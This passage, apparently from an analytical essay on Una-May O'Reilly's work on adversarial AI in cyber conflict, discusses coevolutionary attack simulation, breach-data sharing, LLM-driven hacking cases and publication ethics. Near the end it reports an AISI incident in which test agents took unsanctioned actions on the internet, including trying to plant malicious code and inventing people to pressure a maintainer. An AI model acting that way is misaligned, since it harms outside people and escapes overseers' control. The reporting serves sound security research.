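How much records can help depends on what is new about the attack. They can reveal new combinations of known exploits, as ALFA-Chains showed. They can also help with a new flaw of a familiar type, because a countermeasure against that type may also work on the new flaw. They are much less useful when attackers adopt a new aim. Encryption and extortion were both long familiar when ransomware combined them, but someone searching a catalogue of software flaws would not have been looking for extortion.

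Evidence in THE Journal that AI is mostly speeding up familiar attacks suggests that records still cover much of what defenders face. O'Reilly's bank comparison, however, is about attacks that the records don't cover.

Simulated contests can go further than records because a coevolutionary algorithm can produce attacks that nobody has tried. Hemberg and O'Reilly describe EvoAPT, a simulation in which O'Reilly's group combined the two approaches by setting known attack patterns from BRON against software updates and monitoring. Different attacks came to dominate depending on how the defenders chose what to fix, for example whether they concentrated on recent attacks. Because it relied on BRON's patterns, EvoAPT could explore how known attacks spread but not invent new kinds.

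A language model might supply more inventive attacks. In July 2025 Woods reported that O'Reilly was combining language models with coevolutionary algorithms. Her group's earlier paper, *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model* (Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly, 2024), presents an evolutionary algorithm that uses a language model to write and alter programs, along with a small demonstration. Hemberg and colleagues tried the idea on attackers and defenders in their 2025 simulation of two nations in conflict. One version of their algorithm sent an agent's code to a language model with a description of the task and asked for a modified version, instead of altering the code at random. They wanted to see whether the model's coding skill and any knowledge of security would lead to more meaningful changes.

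The outcome depended heavily on the model and the wording of the request. So when no attack appears, a defender can't easily tell whether the attack is impractical or whether a different wording might have produced it.

The group does not appear to have published a more developed combination of language models and coevolution since. The 2026 programme of GECCO, a conference on evolutionary computation, lists a paper on coevolution by O'Reilly and three colleagues, but the paper's title mentions constrained hardware and not language models. Woods's 2026 profile describes language models that draw on BRON, and an extended version of the database that Hemberg jokingly calls "BRON++", but it does not describe a system that combines language models with coevolution.

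### Sharing breach data

Once the first victim of an attack tells other companies about it, the attack is no longer new to them. O'Reilly told Woods that the right time to share information, "in a private and safe setting", is when it "feels wrong" to do so. She said pooled accounts of breaches help people like her model attackers' strategies and tactics and predict what they will do next. These accounts could also fill gaps in the public record. According to Hemberg and O'Reilly, MITRE's catalogue of tactics and techniques is based on advanced persistent threats and includes only common methods, so it may be a poor guide to ordinary crime.

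A company that discloses a break-in may face lawsuits, lose customers, or show other attackers which of its defences failed. Sharing privately reduces these risks but doesn't remove the temptation to let others do the sharing. Suppose ten similar companies each suffer a different attack. If they all share, each knows about ten attacks. But a company that keeps quiet while the other nine share also knows about all ten, without taking any risk. If every company reasons this way, each knows only about the attack it suffered.

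A pool could admit only companies that contribute, but it would be hard to check whether members were reporting their worst breaches. Confidentiality would also make the pool's predictions harder to test, because outside researchers could not check a model built on private reports, whereas anyone can inspect the records in BRON. Companies outside the pool might not get its warnings until an attack had reached them.

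## Risks and dual use of AI in cyber conflict

Attackers can also read the public catalogues behind BRON, and a language model trained on the web has probably learned much of their content. O'Reilly told Woods that technology is "a double-edged sword" that defenders can use just as well as attackers.

### What attackers gain

O'Reilly says generative AI helps attackers mainly before the attack, by letting them prepare faster, more accurately and in greater volume. She told Mokslo Lietuva that attacks may also become "a little bit more adaptive", and that fake images and videos will make it easier to trick people into handing over a password. She said the quality of the deception is new, as is how quickly the deceiver can react and keep it going.

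She had helped to test a language model as an attacker two years earlier. For *LLMs Killed the Script Kiddie* (Moskal, Laney and colleagues, 2023), she and her co-authors connected GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, to a test network containing one deliberately vulnerable machine. The model proposed an action, software carried it out, and the model read the result and proposed the next one. In a more systematic test, they exposed ten services one at a time and gave the model ten attempts at each. It gained access in 51 of the 100 attempts, succeeding at least six times on each of six services and never on the other four.

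The test was easy because the model started inside a network that nobody was defending, yet it still failed to get the stolen files out. The researchers admitted that a novice could have found similar instructions with a web search. But the model saved the novice the work of adapting the instructions and interpreting the results, so they concluded that attacking had become easier. They expected script kiddies to become effective against "somewhat stronger defenses", and could only speculate about mercenaries and state groups. They also argued that language models would speed up the arms race, a stronger claim than O'Reilly makes in her interviews.

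The prediction about weak attackers now looks too modest. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a lone French-speaking activist who used Claude against European political parties, media and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform. Anthropic concluded that individuals could now sustain campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. However, it chose its most notable cases, so they are weak evidence about the typical attacker.

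For the strongest models, the evidence fits O'Reilly's emphasis on speed and volume. In April 2026, early users of cyber models from Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that they saw greater speed and scale and more working exploits, but no entirely new ways of hacking (*New AI tools speed up known hacking tactics, early testers say*). They said the models still depended on experienced operators. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

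When O'Reilly spoke, accuracy was the most doubtful gain. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign in which Claude sometimes claimed to have stolen credentials that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. In April 2026, however, Isaac Evans of the security company Semgrep told Axios that OpenAI's new model could "cut through its own hallucinations". Semgrep had received an OpenAI grant to evaluate the model.

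### Are fast attacks new?

Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, argues in *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) that attackers have been automating for decades and that defenders don't need AI to stop them. His best example is SQL Slammer, a 2003 worm whose infections doubled every 8.5 seconds, and language models are slow by comparison. He adds that most criminals take the easiest route, buying a ready-made service, and that few have adopted generative AI.

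*Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, a post on the flyingpenguin blog, agrees with Hutchins about defence but not about the evidence. Hutchins relies on what he saw during years inside criminal infrastructure, which nobody else can check. The post also cites published session logs of an amateur in Addis Ababa who used consumer AI tools to break into at least 14 companies.

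Hutchins is right about raw speed, but a worm does the same thing to every machine. It has very little adversarial intelligence in O'Reilly's sense, because it doesn't change its plan when something unexpected happens. Language models can speed up the parts of an attack that used to need a person to read, think and decide. AI agents used in attacks can also be considerably more than "a little bit" adaptive. Anthropic described a Russian espionage group whose agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it.

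Hutchins's advice still holds in this example. According to flyingpenguin, the defences he recommends include dividing a network into segments, quarantining machines automatically and changing credentials. None of these requires the defender to recognise a particular piece of malware. O'Reilly doesn't claim that only AI can stop AI, and her group mostly uses AI before an attack. For instance, a company could use ALFA-Chains to decide where to put the barriers Hutchins recommends.

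### Autonomous agents inside a network

O'Reilly was more reassuring about autonomous AI agents. She told Woods that concern about them is legitimate, but that attackers are "highly unlikely" to deploy agents that consult a language model while running in networks or devices, because "you would detect something running that was making calls to a language model."

Her conclusion about likelihood follows from her point about detection only if defenders are watching for such calls and attackers care about being discovered. A spy who hopes to stay for months cares a great deal, but a thief may need only an afternoon. In one case that Anthropic investigated, criminals went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. The calls also may not stand out if the target's own staff and software use language models all day.

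Attackers had tried something similar before Woods's profile appeared in July 2025. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published that November, in June Google had identified a Russian government-backed group using malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. The malware got commands from an outside language model and ran them on the victim's computer. This was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in live operations.

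PROMPTSTEAL ran the model's answers blindly and had only two fixed jobs, collecting information about the computer and copying documents. This made it a very limited agent, and it arguably falls outside what O'Reilly meant by "intelligent" and "autonomous". But its operators evidently accepted the risk that someone would notice its calls to the model, which is the risk she expected to deter them.

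Google classed two other programs of this kind as experimental. One of them, PROMPTLOCK, made headlines for weeks as the first AI-powered ransomware, although Hutchins points out that it was a New York university's research project and nobody had used it in a real attack. Google's John Hultquist told Assured (2025) that most of this malware was experimental but "a step forward from hypothetical". In February 2026, Google was still reporting malware that called Google's Gemini model while running, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026).

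A larger gap is that O'Reilly's reassurance doesn't cover an agent running on the attacker's own computer. Such an agent can move through a victim's network from outside without the victim ever seeing a call to a language model. The espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 worked this way. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to exploitation.

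Anthropic, not the victims, detected this group from its calls to a language model. So O'Reilly's point about detection still holds to some extent when attackers rent a model from a company that monitors its use, but not when they run their own copy. flyingpenguin objects that nobody has corroborated Anthropic's account, and the company is the only source for the percentages.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) provides better evidence on how common such operations are. It analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69 percent used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, and only 6.5 percent used it to move from machine to machine inside a network. This strongly supports O'Reilly's view that attackers mainly use AI before an attack. The sample includes only attackers whom Anthropic caught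 and whose activities it could describe in detail, so it may miss the most careful ones.

Between the first and second halves of that year, tool development became less common, while activities that imply access to a victim's network became more common. The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 percent, though better detection may explain part of the increase. By September 2026, Anthropic reported that the 2025 campaign's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it had investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

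O'Reilly's claim was therefore roughly right about intelligent agents planted inside a victim's network, which still appear to be rare, but it was a poor guide to the danger from autonomous agents in general. She was more cautious in a 2023 paper with Moskal and colleagues, where they called it an "alarming potential outcome" that autonomous, adaptive agents might emerge and carry on the arms race with less human involvement.

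### Publishing and withholding

Research on artificial attackers may help real ones, so researchers have to decide how much to publish. At the 2019 workshop, Jay Stokes of Microsoft Research asked whether releasing data sets gives adversaries too much useful information. According to the National Academies' paraphrase, O'Reilly answered that she assumes adversaries can eventually replicate any researcher's work, and that the more important question is how to make attacks too expensive.

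Two others at the workshop also favoured openness. Rao Kambhampati argued that researchers have to share models and try to break them, or they may have a false sense of security. Wenke Lee thought the benefits of releasing attack data outweigh the risks, partly because exposing a cheap attack can force attackers who keep reusing it to spend time and money on a new one.

O'Reilly's assumption is plausible for a state-backed group but not for the script kiddies at the bottom of her spectrum. Suppose that ten specialists would need six months to rebuild a researcher's attack tool. An intelligence service could do that work itself, so publishing the tool would save it six months. But publication would also make the tool available to a teenager with a laptop, who could not have built it.

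O'Reilly's argument for publication also conflicts with her aim of making attacks harder, since secrecy is one way to do that. She says adversaries would need extra people and resources without publication, so publishing makes their work easier. Her argument does show that secrecy can't permanently protect anyone against a capable opponent, but a delay is still valuable if defenders use it to fix things.

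O'Reilly has been more cautious in practice than in her argument. She told the workshop that her team did not release the tax project's code for identifying evasion schemes. The team still had to decide how much to include in the accompanying publication so that it would be useful to honest researchers without giving tax avoiders a tool. O'Reilly said that the case taught her team and students to discuss ethics early in a project. Wealthy tax avoiders can hire advisers to find the same schemes, so withholding the code makes most sense as a way to keep the tool from people who can't afford advisers.

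In the 2023 paper, Moskal, O'Reilly and their colleagues acknowledged that their design had "a clear dual use" and that anyone with programming expertise could build something similar. They published the work to "inspire counter-measures to the inevitable". Publishing was reasonable because the agent was weak and used a model that was already available to anybody, but it would be harder to defend for a tool that gave amateurs new capabilities.

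Anthropic faced a similar decision with Mythos Preview. In April 2026, under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Guru and colleagues say that the programme also lets Anthropic study a model's offensive capabilities and design safeguards before wider release. Axios reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected open-source and Chinese developers to match the model's cyber capabilities within six to 12 months. Amodei shared O'Reilly's assumption that others can catch up, but Anthropic restricted the model anyway to give defenders a head start.

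The head start may have been shorter than Amodei expected. According to flyingpenguin, the company AISLE reproduced a showcase Mythos finding with all eight open-weight models it tested, which anyone can download. But reproducing a published finding is easier than discovering it, because the researcher already knows there is something to find.

Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public in June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. In September Anthropic said it had found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. That is encouraging, although it depends on Anthropic's ability to detect misuse. The company also described a Russian-speaking criminal who tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed. Restricting a model makes it a target, but its owner, unlike a researcher who publishes code,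 can monitor who uses it and cut off their access.

### Trust and human oversight

More broadly, O'Reilly worries about people relying on AI as much as about people misusing it. She told Mokslo Lietuva that language models risk making decisions "at a very high speed without human oversight", and could harm people if those decisions affect safety. She said people who know they should check an answer often don't, because they are in a hurry or it is human nature to trust. She also thought chatbots encourage misplaced trust by seeming intelligent and friendly, and compared the risk of trusting a machine's decision to that of a teenager socialising with a chatbot instead of friends.

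She attributed part of the danger to the nature of language models. "We call them stochastic parrots", she said, meaning that they make statistical predictions from past evidence and appear to have a deep understanding that they lack. As an example, she said an early version of ChatGPT tended to pick option C in multiple-choice questions because C had more often been correct in its training data. She added that developers had since done a lot to remove this kind of bias.

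The word "parrots" no longer describes well what these models can achieve. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean community certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Claude could not have copied this proof, because nobody had found one before. O'Reilly may still be right that the models work by statistical prediction, but that evidently doesn't prevent them from producing new and correct mathematics. She said in the same interview that AI could "help us discover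 new things mathematically".

O'Reilly's advice to check a model's answers doesn't depend on the comparison to parrots. The proof is trustworthy because Lean checked every line, but a security team that asks a model whether to shut down a hospital's network has no equivalent way to check the answer. A more capable model may make the problem worse, since people have less reason to check a system that is usually right.

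In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an example of AI acting without enough oversight. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber security challenge on simulated networks, using seven models. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

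AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Some of the instructions were also faulty and made the task appear impossible within its intended scope. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. Bruce Schneier (2026) read the prompt and concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any.

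Schneier's reading makes the incident more relevant to O'Reilly's work. She wants artificial attackers that learn, plan and find routes the designers did not foresee. An agent that is good at this may also find routes out of the exercise, and nobody can write a rule against every route in advance.

Her group's own attackers have had much less freedom. In Dark Horse, the attacker can choose only how to scan a simulated network, so even a surprising strategy cannot affect a real one. ALFA-Chains lists possible attacks and leaves people to try them. The 2023 agent carried out attacks, but in a closed test network with a single target, and Moskal and colleagues limited its total actions, failures and repetitions to prevent "run-away agents". They also regretted that its fixed stages might exclude much of what human attackers do, though loosening those stages to make the agent more realistic would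 also make it harder to contain.

AISI now plans to justify internet access case by case, monitor agents while they run, and limit in advance what they can reach. Monitoring matters because the misbehaviour went on from July 25 to July 28 before a general security alert revealed it. AISI then contained it within about an hour. O'Reilly's warning about fast decisions without oversight applies here to the testers, because although people were in charge of the exercise, for three days nobody was watching closely enough to intervene.
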